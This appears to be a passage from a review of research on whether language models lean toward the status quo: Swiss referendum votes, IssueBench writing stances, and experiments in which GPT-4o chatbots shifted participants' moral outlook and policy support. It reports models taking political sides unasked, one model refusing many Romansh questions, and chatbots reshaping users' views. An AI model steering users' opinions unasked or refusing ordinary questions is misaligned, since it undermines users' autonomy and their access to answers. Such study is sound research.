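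GPT-5.4's strong record is suspect because its training data may have included news reports of the results. Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the voters. But this check is weak because it relies on few later votes. For example, Command A's agreement fell from 80% to 75% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 75% to 62.5%, but each had only eight later votes, so one vote moves the figure by 12.5 points. Memorization could still plausibly explain much of GPT-5.4's success, but it cannot explain Grok's votes, since a model that had memorized the results would have voted yes far more often.

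Barmettler also asked the questions in French, Italian and Romansh. Grok's share of yes votes stayed between 6% and 17% in every language. Mistral's rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Llama, which had no significant lean in German, voted yes 94% of the time in Italian. Since the proposals were the same in every language, these results are weak evidence that Mistral or Llama has a consistent attitude to change. The evidence is stronger for Grok, but its share of yes votes rose to 25% of the questions it answered when it got the full text with arguments from both sides.

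### Essays instead of votes

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for an essay or a blog post than for a one-word answer, and a model that would refuse to vote may still take a side in what it writes. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IssueBench* by combining 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests, both taken from real conversations. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to neutrally worded requests took the same position.

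All eight models had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. Some of these defaults were the balanced answers that developers' neutrality rules call for. Of GPT-4o mini's 180 default stances, 69 were neutral and 111 were for or against. A few of the one-sided answers, such as condemnations of domestic violence, are unobjectionable, but most of the issues are politically contested.

This is good evidence that models often fail to withhold judgment even when nobody has asked for their view, but it doesn't show whether they favor the status quo. On the 20 issues where Röttger and colleagues could make the comparison, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States, but Democrats want to change some laws and keep others. Someone could extend the study by recording which stance on each issue matches current law in a given country and checking whether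 the models lean toward it.

### Whether users pick up the tendency

Cheung and Maier's team did not study how people react to biased advice, but Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their second experiment, 274 Americans worked through 20 moral dilemmas, alone or in discussion with one of the chatbots. The participants then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and compulsory vaccination. The researchers never asked the chatbots to argue about these policies.

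People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot became more inclined to judge by moral rules, and this shift was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The other chatbot made people more inclined to judge by consequences, but that shift had no significant effect on their support for any policy. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to omission bias. Someone who worries about breaking moral rules may feel more responsible for harm done by a new policy than by an old one.

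The explanation is reasonable, and the mix of policies makes a simple shift to the left or right unlikely. But many of the policies, such as compulsory organ donation and harsher interrogation of terrorists, conflict with moral rules that people might apply just as strictly to an existing law. Participants considered only whether to adopt the policies. If half had instead considered whether to repeal them, we could tell whether the chatbot had made people resist change or only dislike these particular policies.

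In an earlier experiment with 124 people, the shifts in moral inclination were still present two weeks after the conversations. These results suggest that a model can make its users more resistant to change by arguing for a moral outlook, as both chatbots did. They do not show what happens when a model withholds judgment.

### General or peculiar to some models

Many, but not all, of the AI models that researchers have tested lean toward inaction. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, five of them in a supplementary test, and found more omission bias than action bias in 10. The exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Some of the lean is probably a habit of saying "no", though how much is unknown.

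Resistance to changing the law seems limited to a few models. Only two of the eight in the Swiss study showed it, and Mistral showed it in some languages but not others. Grok 4.20 rejected nearly every Swiss proposal, while Grok 4.3 was slightly more prone to action than to inaction in OMIT. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ, but it is a reason not to predict how a model will treat existing laws from how it responds to a case such as an injured deer.

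Many of the models in these studies are also old. Cheung and Maier's team and Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2024, and none of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models tested, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, appear only in Huang's study, which did not measure a preference for inaction. Larger models showed less bias in OMIT, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But Huang found that the newest models were not the least biased, although Opus 5 showed only small biases of any kind when it reasoned at full length. To find out whether a current model favors the status quo, someone would have to test that model in the language its users speak, preferably without requiring yes-or-no answers.
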